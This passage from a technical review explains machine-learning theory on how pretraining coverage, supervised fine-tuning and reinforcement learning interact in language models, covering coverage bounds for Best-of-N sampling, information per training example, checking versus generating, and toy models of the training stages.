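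A method can lack some of these features and still count as RL. Offline RL doesn't explore, yet few people deny that it is RL. REINFORCE can't plan the depot route either, since it reinforces only trips that somebody has made. GRPO, as Han and colleagues describe it, gives every token in a response the same credit, which is a very crude form of credit assignment. Language also offers fewer chances to combine trips, because the state is all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. A learner can still generalise from one text to a similar one, but a model trained by likelihood can do that as well.

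The case for the equivalence is strongest when a model generates its own data, a reliable test filters them, and sampling continues as the model improves. SFT and RL then differ only in step size. The case weakens as each condition is removed. With a fixed set of filtered responses, SFT maximises a bound on reward that loosens as the model changes. With unfiltered human text, the bound no longer relates to reward, and only the gradient identity still holds. Even then, writing SFT as RL has helped researchers invent methods, because they can change the factor 1/π and the distribution *q*. Such a method may work even if the stated reason for it is wrong. For example, Li and colleagues' correction removes one popular reason for cancelling the 1/π, that the factor makes gradients explode, but cancelling it may still help if the tokens a model considers unlikely are often mistakes.

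## Theory: why a model must cover good answers before they can be selected

RL and repeated SFT on filtered samples both strengthen good answers that the model has already produced, so neither can start until the model produces one. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates *N* responses to a prompt and a scorer picks the best, has the same requirement but involves no training. Chen and colleagues used this simpler case to work out what a model must learn in pretraining for later selection to succeed, and why next-token prediction tends to teach it.

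### The coverage profile

Their measure compares the model, π̂, with a target distribution π, such as the one that produced the training data. For each response, divide the target's probability by the model's. The coverage profile, Cov_N, is the share of the target's responses for which this ratio is at least *N*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

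Despite its name, Cov_N measures failures of coverage, so lower values are better. It ranges from 0, when the model makes none of the target's responses *N* times too unlikely, to 1, when it makes all of them that unlikely.

In the earlier prime-number example, people say "11" 49.5% of the time and the concentrated model outputs it 1% of the time. This makes "11" 49.5 times too unlikely under the model, so the model's Cov₁₀ is 0.495 and its Cov₅₀ is 0. The spread-out model makes no answer more than 1.5 times too unlikely, so its Cov₂ is 0. A model that only outputs "7" has a Cov_N of 0.505 for every *N*. *N* works like a sampling budget, because fifty tries can make up for an answer being fifty times too rare. More tries don't help if the model never outputs the answer.

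KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while Cov_N measures how often the ratio is large. Two models with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different values of Cov_N.

### Why it governs Best-of-N

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any factor *M* where Cov_M is at most one half, Best-of-N with at least 2*M* log(1/ε) samples scores within Cov_M + ε of the target policy, for any reward between 0 and 1. For example, if Cov₁₀₀ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, then 922 samples bring the model within 0.06 of the target. The proof gives the model no credit for the 5% of the target's responses that the model is at least 100 times less likely to produce than the target is. For the rest, 922 samples will almost certainly include a response as good as the target's.

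They also prove a converse. For any model and any *N*, there is a pass/fail test on which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov₂N. This test passes exactly the responses that are at least 2*N* times as likely under the target as under the model. The target passes with probability Cov₂N. One sample from the model passes with at most 1/(2*N*) of that probability, so the chance that at least one of *N* samples passes is at most half of Cov₂N.

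This test is about as hard for the model as a test can be, and real ones are often easier. If a checker accepted any prime, the concentrated model would pass 99% of the time on its first try, even though its Cov₁₀ is 0.495. Good coverage is therefore necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the scorer rewards, but a model with poor coverage can still do well on a particular task. For reasoning problems, Chen and colleagues mention a weaker, answer-level version of coverage, which compares the probabilities of final answers and ignores the working. A model can have good answer-level coverage while giving almost no probability to the particular solutions in the data.

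### What KL divergence can guarantee

A response that the model makes *N* times too unlikely adds log *N* to the average that defines KL divergence. If the average is small, there can't be many such responses. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound, valid for *N* of at least *e*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

The logarithms are natural, so KL is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Dividing *N* by *e* allows for responses that the model makes too likely, which lower the average. With a KL of 1 nat and *N* = 1,000, the bound is 1/5.9, or about 0.17. With the same KL and *N* = 1,000,000, it is about 0.08, and lowering it to 0.05 takes more than a billion samples.

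The bound is useless for long responses, because the KL of a whole response is the sum of the KLs at its tokens. A model that is off by only 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. At *N* = 1,000 the bound is then 1.7, which is uninformative because the share can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 10⁴⁴ samples.

Better training doesn't necessarily avoid this growth. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models and show that, for any method of picking a member from *n* examples of *H* tokens each, some data distribution in the family gives a KL of at least *H*/(4*n*) with probability at least one quarter. The KL bound on coverage also can't be tightened for all pairs of distributions. Suppose "yes" has probability 10% under the target and 0.01% under the model. Cov₁₀₀₀ is then 0.100, the KL is 0.596, and the bound gives 0.101. A better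 guarantee has to use some property of the models that likelihood training produces.

### A rare answer missing from the data

Chen and colleagues use a simple case, a single prompt with two possible responses, to show how KL divergence and coverage can differ. If one response has probability 0.001 and each dataset has 500 examples, about 61% of datasets won't contain that response. Maximum likelihood then gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001 for every *N*, because the model still covers the other 99.9% of the target's responses.

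With 10,000 examples, the rare response appears about ten times, and the model gives it a tenth of its true probability or less in only about one dataset in 2,000. Either the response is too rare to matter much, or the dataset contains enough of it to learn from. In both cases, the share of the target that the model fails to cover is at most about 1/*n* for *n* examples, times a factor that depends on how certain we want to be.

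A real language model would give the missing response a tiny probability instead of zero, so the KL would be large but finite, and the same reasoning would apply. KL grows as the model gives the responses it missed less probability, while Cov_N measures only how much the model missed. A small Cov_N is therefore reassuring as long as we won't want the rare response later.

### The main theorem

Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to any class of models, provided the class contains the true data distribution. It measures the richness of a class by sorting its models into groups, with two models in the same group if their log-probabilities for every response differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, and taking the logarithm of the number of groups. For *N* of at least 8, with high probability and up to constant factors, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

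$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\log N}\,\Big(\text{fine term}\Big) \;+\; \Big(\text{coarse term}\Big)$$

The fine term is the richness at a very small tolerance, divided by the number of training examples, plus the tolerance itself. This is the usual error term for learning a distribution accurately, and it is large because a small tolerance creates many groups. Its contribution is divided by log *N*, so increasing *N* from 10 to 1,000 cuts that contribution to a third.

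The coarse term is the richness at a very large tolerance, one proportional to log *N*, again divided by the number of examples. Few models differ by that much, so this term is usually small, but it isn't divided by log *N*. It accounts for responses missing from the dataset, like the rare one above, which extra samples from the model can't restore. For simple model classes the coarse term dominates, so raising *N* improves the bound only modestly.

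The proof shows why likelihood training favours coverage. Suppose a model gives 5% of the target distribution's responses probabilities at least *N* times too low. About 5% of the training examples will be such responses, and on each the model's log-likelihood will be at least log *N* below the target distribution's. The model can make up only a limited amount on the other examples, so with enough data its total log-likelihood falls below the target distribution's, and maximum likelihood training won't select it. Any loss beyond log *N* doesn't affect the argument, so response length and extreme probability ratios don't appear in the bound.

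The number of examples needed can still depend on length through the richness of the model class. For linear models with very many features, Chen and colleagues replace length with a quantity that roughly counts pivotal tokens, the places where the text could plausibly continue in several ways. A 1,000-token proof with twenty pivotal tokens then behaves more like a text of length twenty. If every token is pivotal, the number of examples needed grows with length.

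The theorem also assumes that training maximises the likelihood exactly. Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each sequence in a single pass over the data, can make coverage worsen in proportion to response length. Normalising the size of each update removes this dependence in their linear setting. They suggest, but don't prove, that Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales updates similarly, may have the same benefit.

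### When lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on path-finding puzzles. Each prompt lists the edges of a graph with a start, an end, and eight layers of four nodes in between, and the model has to write out a path from start to end. Most nodes are dead ends. Two of the layers have two usable nodes, one with an even number and one with an odd number, so every graph has four valid paths. The data include only one of them. In 90% of the graphs, that path goes through the node that is even in even-numbered layers and odd in odd-numbered ones. In the other 10%, it goes through the other usable node. The prompt determines which kind of graph it is, but working this out takes a calculation over half of the graph's nodes that the small transformer couldn't learn.

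They first pretrained the model on equal shares of these two kinds of graph and a third kind with randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. KL divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but Cov_N fell at first and then rose in the second half, as fitting the more common kind of graph made the model worse at the less common kind.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds apart and divides its probability between the two candidate paths:

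| Split between the two paths | KL (nats) | Cov₅ | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 96.5% |

Likelihood training moves the model from the upper row to the lower one. Its first guess gets much better, but it becomes less likely to find the right path within ten guesses. In the actual experiment, KL and Cov_N predicted pass@N across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) about equally well for small *N*, but Cov_N predicted it better for large *N*.

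A companion experiment used paths with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and end. The easy graphs, 94% of the data, had only one valid path. Another 5% had a fork in half of their layers and a rule too hard for the model to learn from the examples it saw, and the remaining 1% had randomly chosen paths. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, while the final Cov_N didn't change. Guessing at a fork adds 0.69 nats to the KL for that graph, so longer hard graphs, which have more forks, add more. But hard graphs are still only 5% of the data, which limits how much they can add to Cov_N.

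Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to produce these effects, and their models had only six layers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models, using five SFT checkpoints with three random seeds each. The higher a checkpoint's pass@1 before RL, the worse it tended to do after RL, with a rank correlation of −0.75. Pass@64 before RL was positively correlated with performance after RL, at +0.57. In robot control, *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found that among checkpoints with similar pass@1, those with higher pass@k at large *k* did better after RL.

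The rise in Cov_N during the graph experiment is consistent with the main theorem, which assumes that the model class contains the data distribution. That assumption failed in practice because the small transformer couldn't learn the distinction that the data depended on. Chen and colleagues prove that without this assumption, maximum likelihood can select a model with bad coverage even if a better one is available. Suppose the right answer to every prompt is "heads" or "tails" with equal probability, and 99% of prompts are common and 1% are rare. Model A gives "heads" a probability of 30% on common prompts and 50% on rare ones. Model B gives it 50% on common prompts and 0.05% on rare ones. A's Cov₂ is 0, while B makes half the answers to rare prompts 1,000 times too unlikely. But A's KL is 0.086 and B's is 0.031, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects B.

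No real network contains the exact distribution of web text, so this is a serious gap between the theorem and practice. It also gives developers a reason not to choose checkpoints by loss alone. The obvious alternative, choosing by Cov_N, is impossible for human text, because nobody knows the probability that the authors of the web would have written a particular page. (In distillation the target is a teacher model, whose probabilities are available.)

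Chen and colleagues propose a tournament instead. For each checkpoint, they count the held-out examples to which another checkpoint gives at least *N* times as much probability. They repeat the count against every other checkpoint and keep the one whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this selected checkpoints with better pass@N than choosing by KL. *TailSFT* (2026) uses pass@K at large *K* as a stand-in for coverage, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. But pass@K measures success on particular problems, including lucky final answers, and it can saturate. In the SFT study, pass@64 ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932, too narrow a range for choosing checkpoints.

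### What a model inherits from its corpus

So far the target has been the training data, which is rarely what anyone wants from the finished model. Let π_D be the distribution of the corpus and π_T a policy that does the later task well. Chen and colleagues connect the two with a chain rule, which holds for any factor *K* of at least 2, as long as *N* is at least 2*K*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_T\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;\le\; K\cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{N/K}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi) \;+\; \mathrm{Cov}_K(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

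The last term measures how well the corpus covers the task, and the term before it measures how well the model covers the corpus.

Their example is a corpus that gives a correct response 10% of the time. π_T is the corpus with its wrong responses removed. Each correct response is then ten times as likely under π_T as in the corpus, so with *K* at 10 (strictly, slightly above 10), the last term disappears. If the model leaves 0.5% of the corpus uncovered at *N* = 100, it leaves at most 5% of the correct responses uncovered at *N* = 1,000. Because the corpus is only 10% correct, selection needs ten times as many samples, and the uncovered share can be ten times as large, since in the worst case everything the model missed was correct.

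So a mostly wrong corpus can be enough, but only if the share of good answers in it is well above the share of text that the model fails to cover. If only one answer in a thousand were correct and the model left 0.5% of the corpus uncovered, it could have missed every correct answer, and the bound would be uninformative. More data can help even at the same low accuracy. The uncovered share shrinks as the corpus grows, so answers that were too rare to learn in a small corpus become learnable in a large one.

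In theory, adding bad text also does less harm than one might expect. Suppose we double a corpus by adding only wrong answers, so that its accuracy falls from 10% to 5%. The multiplier *K* rises from 10 to 20, but for simple model classes the uncovered share roughly halves, so the product stays about the same. The main drawback is that we need twice as many samples. This assumes the model has enough capacity to represent both the right and the wrong answers. A small model may lose some of the right answers when it fits the wrong ones, as the transformer did in the graph experiment, which is one reason filtering a pretraining corpus can still help.

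Missing answers are much harder to fix. If the corpus gives zero probability to every response that would solve the task, the last term of the chain rule is 1 for every *K*, and further training on the same distribution doesn't change it. The model may still solve the task, because models generalise, and a corpus may lack a particular proof but contain every technique the proof uses. The theory compares the probabilities of complete responses and doesn't model this kind of generalisation. Chen and colleagues list a more semantic notion of coverage as future work.

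In a hypothetical comparison, corpus A is right 10% of the time on every kind of problem, while corpus B is always right on 80% of the kinds and contains nothing useful about the rest. If each model reproduces its corpus faithfully, a single answer is right 10% of the time with A and 80% of the time with B. With fifty samples and a reliable checker, A reaches 99.5% and B stays at 80%. So B is better if the model's first answer goes straight to a user, but A is better if the model will go through selection. Without a reliable checker, A loses its advantage because there is no way to tell its right answers from the wrong ones, which are nine times as common.

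### From Best-of-N to RL

Chen and colleagues prove results for Best-of-N but not for RL. They expect RL to need some form of coverage too, but acknowledge that nobody knows the minimal conditions. In RL, unlike in Best-of-N, the sampling model changes during training, so good coverage at the start may not last.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed one sense in which coverage is necessary. In their framework, a learner can obtain responses only by sampling from the model. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for a response to the base model's, so a larger ratio means worse coverage. For linear models, any algorithm needs at least on the order of this many samples, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the best policy close to the base model. The number of graded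 answers can stay small even when coverage is poor, so poor coverage increases the computation needed more than the feedback. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports the practical result in language models, where RL with a sparse reward failed when the starting model almost never produced the desired behaviour.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that good starting coverage isn't sufficient for every RL method. It constructs a problem in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best response, so Best-of-N solves it easily. REINFORCE raises the expected reward throughout, yet it can drive the probability of the best response almost to zero before recovering. The number of steps it needs to recover grows exponentially as the required accuracy gets stricter.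 This happens even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Reward can rise while coverage falls. Suppose the best answer has reward 1 and probability 1/6, a decent answer has reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a useless answer has reward 0 and probability 1/6. The first policy-gradient step raises the score of the decent answer more than twice as much as that of the best one, because the model samples the decent answer four times as often. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best answer is slightly less likely than before. The drop is tiny here and soon reverses, but it is severe in Huang and colleagues' problem. With a single prompt and a pass/fail reward, coverage can't fall as expected reward rises, because the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer. Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference model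 in the KL penalty to the latest version of the policy at regular intervals. With a strong penalty and accurate optimisation between resets, for most prompts the model keeps producing the best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

Checking the steps of a response can reduce what the base model has to cover. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies linear models and prompts that each have one correct response. If a grader scores only complete responses, the number of queries needed to improve on prompts that the base model can't already solve may grow exponentially with response length. For 20 tokens with ten options each, that is on the order of 10²⁰ queries. If the grader also checks whether each partial response is correct so far, the learner can find the right tokens one at a time, which takes on the order of 20 × 10 = 200 queries.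 *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that learners are limited to what the model can reach by ordinary sampling only if they must start every response from the beginning. If a learner can restart from a promising partial solution and the grader can recognise one, the base model needs to make each next step likely enough, even if it would almost never complete the whole solution in one attempt.

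## Theory: why the stages may want different amounts and kinds of data

Coverage explains why pretraining data should be broad, but not how many examples SFT and RL need or how hard those examples should be. One line of theory addresses these questions by counting the information in each example. Others study whether answers are easier to check than to produce, how RL amplifies rare demonstrations, and a toy version of all three stages that is simple enough to solve.

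### Information per example

An observation is informative to the extent that it is surprising. If a model gave the right next token a probability of *p*, seeing that token supplies −log₂ *p* bits. Take the 100-token demonstration from earlier, to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 per token. Each token supplies 0.32 bits, so the demonstration supplies 32. If the model had written its own 100-token answer and a checker had marked it pass or fail, the mark would have supplied at most one bit. For a pass rate of *p*, the average is

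$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is one half. The essay *bits per sample* compares the two kinds of feedback for an answer one token long:

| Chance that the model answers correctly | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
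| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A pass-or-fail mark can't reveal more about the right answer than the answer itself does, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether a guess passes. The essay's formulas assign more information to RL than to supervised learning when the pass rate is above one half, but only because they compare the surprise of one particular answer with an average over outcomes.

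The essay adds that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model learning from scratch by RL would therefore spend most of its training in the upper rows, where it learns almost nothing from each mark. This suggests using RL on problems the model solves about half the time, and moving to harder ones as it improves. When game-playing programs train against themselves, the difficulty adjusts automatically, because the opponent is always about as good as they are.

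Longer responses widen the gap between pretraining and RL in information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits during most of pretraining. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens that ends in a pass or a fail supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. For tasks that take a million tokens, the difference is a factor of about 3 million.

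The total information from an RL run is also small. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, one run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, that is at most 320,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, about 107,000 tokens of text, roughly one novel, hold the same amount. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, which by the same calculation gives at most about seventeen novels' worth of information.

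On this account, nearly everything a model knows has to come from text, and RL needs many episodes to make a comparatively small change. The Oxford Martin essay speculates that the result will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining teaches thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from Ming dynasty politics to Harry Potter fan fiction, whereas RL improves the tasks that developers chose. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but learning one game usually interfered with learning another.

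These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from an example than it contains, though a grader that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit. Much of the information in web text also has very little value, according to the essay itself, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

### Few bits, but relevant ones

That concession matters because RL works much faster than the bit count suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that RL often produces strong gains within ten training steps, in which pretraining would achieve almost nothing. It argues that pretraining's bits come from predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given task, while all of RL's bits concern success at the task.

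A few bits of information can be enough if the model already has the ability and training only needs to select it. Suppose the model can use a thousand methods on a kind of problem, and one of them works. Identifying that one takes about ten bits. Teaching the method from scratch, token by token, might take thousands.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how RL might separate relevant information from the rest. When a model answers the same question several times, its answers differ in wording, order and method. Features that contribute to success correlate with the reward, while the others vary independently of it and cancel out over many samples. A demonstration doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so SFT has to fit the demonstrator's phrasing along with the reasoning.

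If so, RL should need a much smaller change to the model. Morris and colleagues froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only a small set of numbers, each controlling the size of a preset change to the weights. They used GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. With 13 trainable numbers (208 bits in total), RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, and SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million.

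The test is less clean than it looks. The SFT solutions came from another source, so SFT had to fit an unfamiliar style with very little capacity, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The paper also reports a baseline from earlier work in which the same model, before this training, scored 88% on GSM8K, so part of the jump from 76% may be the model learning to format its answers as the grader expects. Averaged over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, the score rose from 40% to 50% with 13 trained parameters and to 55% with all of them trained.

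Thinking Machines found a similar pattern with larger updates. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains a small add-on to its weights. In RL, the smallest standard add-on, with 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised learning, small add-ons did worse than full training once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that repeated SFT on a model's own successful responses does worse than RL. It concludes that the SFT objective itself is also at fault, because predicting every token obscures the signal about success. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because RL also adjusts the probability of every token in a response, and with fresh samples and a pass/fail reward, SFT on the successes has the same gradient direction as REINFORCE.

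The baseline is a likelier source of the difference. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time. SFT on its successes strengthens everything in them, including the habits they share with the failures. RL with a baseline gives each success an advantage of +0.1 and each failure −0.9, so the updates to shared habits cancel. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it makes individual updates much less noisy. This supports a narrower form of Morris and colleagues' idea, in which RL's benefit comes from comparing successes with failures.

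Even highly relevant bits can't teach a language from scratch, so RL needs a strong base model, as the 2026 essay also notes. The essay uses this to explain mid-training, a late period of next-token training on a smaller, more carefully selected mixture. Ordinary web text contains few examples of some kinds of work, such as an assistant completing a long task with software tools. Mid-training on such examples raises the pass rate, so RL's rewards become informative and RL has to change the model less.

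### When checking is easier than generating

The relevance argument assumes that somebody supplies the marks. When developers train on human preferences, people only compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict their choices and then marks new responses from the language model. The data processing inequality, a standard result, implies that the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and sampling new responses adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why this indirect method nevertheless works better than training the language model on the comparisons directly.

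They first prove that under ideal conditions it shouldn't. The usual model of preferences says that the probability of someone preferring *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ depends on the difference in reward:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direct route sets *r*(*y*) = log π(*y*) and fits the policy π to the comparisons. The detour fits *r* first and then runs RL with an entropy bonus, for which the best policy is proportional to *e* to the power *r*(*y*). If reward models and policies can represent exactly the same reward functions, both fits find the same *r*. The RL step then turns log π back into π, and the detour ends where the direct route did. Adding a KL penalty for leaving a reference model gives a similar result.

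In practice the routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They trained one version on the human comparisons. For the other, they drew 25 summaries per post from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. Both versions used the same comparisons, starting model, optimiser and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used smaller fractions of the data.

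Their explanation is that checking is often simpler than generating. In a maze, confirming that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than choosing the right turn at every junction. If simple functions take fewer examples to learn, a modest set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good checker but not a good policy. RL then uses computation to find a policy that scores well under the checker. In effect, it searches only among policies that are best for some simple checker, while direct training searches among all policies.

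Several results fit this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of *N* summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging these summaries is fairly easy. Reward models that scored a whole summary also predicted unseen preferences better than ones built from a policy's token probabilities, even when both were trained on the same data.

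Swamy and colleagues then tried to make the advantage disappear. When they limited summaries to two words, so that writing one was hardly more complicated than judging it, the detour gained only about 1 percentage point. Next they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A checker for this score needs the references, and a model that had them could write the summaries by copying them. Here the detour brought no gain, although the model could still improve, since another pass of direct training raised the score slightly.

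Neither experiment isolates the gap between checking and generating. Two-word summaries also leave much less variety for sampling to explore, and ROUGE-L may be hard for a reward model to learn. The hypothesis predicts that the two routes should become equally good with unlimited data, but the gap between them stayed steady. Swamy and colleagues reply that the dataset is probably still far too small, which may be true but makes the prediction hard to test. They acknowledge that they haven't conclusively ruled out the rival explanations, and all their experiments were on summarisation.

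The puzzle is also weaker when the grader is a program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution, because the grader adds up to one bit of information per attempt that wasn't in the demonstrations. Easy checking still helps, since a short program can grade a solution that nobody on the team could have written. When good demonstrations are expensive, this suggests paying people to judge responses or build checkers, and letting the model write the responses.

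### Rare demonstrations in a large mixture

A pretraining corpus may contain excellent demonstrations of a task scattered among many poor ones. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case using a task called parity, where the input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. The data mixes short examples, which give only the answer, with long ones, which give the running product after each number and end with the answer.

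Long examples are easy to learn from because each step multiplies two numbers. Short ones are extremely hard because the answer depends on every input at once, and changing any one of them flips it. So after pretraining on a mixture in which a share *p* of examples are long, the model writes a long, correct solution with probability *p* and otherwise guesses. Half of the guesses are right, so a sampled answer is correct with probability (1 + *p*)/2.

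Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable next token, the rare ability can vanish completely. The first token of a long solution is the first input, *x*₁. A short answer equals *x*₁ half the time by chance, so overall the first token is *x*₁ with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, and the model outputs it. It must then either continue the solution or stop. Given that the first token was *x*₁, the probability of continuing is

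$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which is more than one half only if *p* is more than one third. Below that threshold, the model stops after one token and is right half the time. In experiments with 50 inputs and 25% long examples, a small transformer was still at chance after nearly 13 million training sequences. Switching to RL took it to 100% after comparatively few samples, and its responses grew from one token to fifty.

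RL only needs to make long responses sufficiently common. As in the two-lever bandit, each round of SFT on the model's correct responses doubles the odds of a long response, because all the long responses are correct but only half the short ones are. If long examples start at 1% of the data, their share rises above one third after six rounds, and if they start at one in a million, it takes nineteen. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified linear model, provided that the share of long examples isn't exponentially small in the number of inputs.

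Doubling the odds corresponds to one bit, so the mixture analysis is a concrete case where a few relevant bits are enough. Pretraining has already taught the model how to multiply step by step, and RL only has to teach it to do so every time. RL needs few rounds, but each round must include enough samples to find a long response, which takes a great many when only one response in a million is long.

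The factor of two is specific to a task where guessing works half the time. In general, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by the success rate of long responses divided by that of short ones. For the product of two 5-digit numbers, a guess is right about once in ten billion attempts, so almost all the solutions left after a single round would be long. But if errors made the long solutions in the corpus succeed less often than guesses, the same process would eliminate them.

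The pattern held in less idealized settings. On 5-digit multiplication with 25% long examples, RL quickly raised accuracy from near zero. On 7-digit multiplication with 10% long examples, the model never learned the long method in pretraining, so RL had nothing to amplify. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with worked solutions in only 5% of the examples. Accuracy during SFT levelled off below that of a model trained on worked solutions throughout, but RL then closed the gap with few samples. With further RL, accuracy kept rising and the model's solutions stopped resembling those in the fine-tuning set. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that RL was by then drawing on abilities from the original pretraining.

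### A regression model of the three stages

The accounts so far treat SFT mainly as a source of information, so it is hard to see why anyone would want less of it. Javanmard and colleagues offer a reason, using linear regression in place of language. Each prompt lists examples that follow a hidden rule. For instance, it might list the size, age and price of several flats, where the price depends on size and age, and the model has to output the weight the rule gives to size and to age. Every prompt has a different rule, so the model has to learn a method for finding rules.

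The mechanism is easiest to see with a single input. Let *y* = *wx*, where *w* is the hidden weight and *x* varies around zero with variance *s*. The average of *x* times *y* is *sw*, so multiplying it by 1/*s* recovers *w*. In pretraining, a one-layer linear transformer learns the multiplier *v* = 1/*s*₀, where *s*₀ is the variance in the pretraining data. With many inputs, *v* becomes a matrix, and directions in which the pretraining inputs barely varied stand for skills that rarely appear in the corpus.

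After pretraining, the model may refine its estimate in several steps, as a stand-in for reasoning. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *vs*, where *s* is now the variance in the new task. The table compares a direction that pretraining represented well with one that it neglected, when the new task adds 0.5 to the variance of each. (It assumes very long prompts, which remove some small corrections.)

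| | Well represented | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in pretraining | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stored multiplier | 1 | 10 |
| Variance in the new task | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Error factor per step | −0.5 | −5 |
| Error after three steps, relative to the start | −0.125 | −125 |

In the well-represented direction, the first estimate is off by half, but three steps reduce the error to an eighth, so the base model has an ability that its first answer doesn't reveal. In the neglected direction, every further step makes the answer worse. Balanced pretraining data prevent this by ensuring that no direction has a tiny variance. This is what Javanmard and colleagues mean by saying that balance creates latent abilities.

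In this model, SFT demonstrates every intermediate estimate, each of which closes a fixed fraction η of the remaining gap. SFT therefore sets the multiplier *v* directly to η/*s* in the directions its data cover and leaves the pretrained value elsewhere. The most useful examples lie in the neglected directions, where the base model's errors are largest, and SFT should use hard examples in this sense. This model does not include examples that are hard because they are ambiguous or wrong.

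More SFT data can harm the model because real examples rarely involve only the skill it lacks. A mathematics demonstration also contains ordinary English, though perhaps of a narrow kind. Suppose the pretraining inputs had a variance of 1 in some direction, and the model correctly learned a multiplier of 1 there. If the SFT inputs have a variance of only 0.01 in that direction, η is 0.5 and the prompts are very long, SFT changes the multiplier to 50. Each prompt sets the multiplier in only one direction, so a few prompts leave most of what pretraining learned intact, but as many prompts as there are dimensions overwrite all of it.

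In simulations with 400 dimensions and this kind of interference, test error fell as the number of SFT prompts grew, then rose to a peak at about 400 prompts, then fell again. When interference was strong, the error never returned to its earlier minimum. A peak where the number of examples equals the number of unknowns is typical of models that fit their training data exactly. Javanmard and colleagues analyse such a fit, but developers fine-tune language models with small steps and usually stop early, so real SFT may do less damage.

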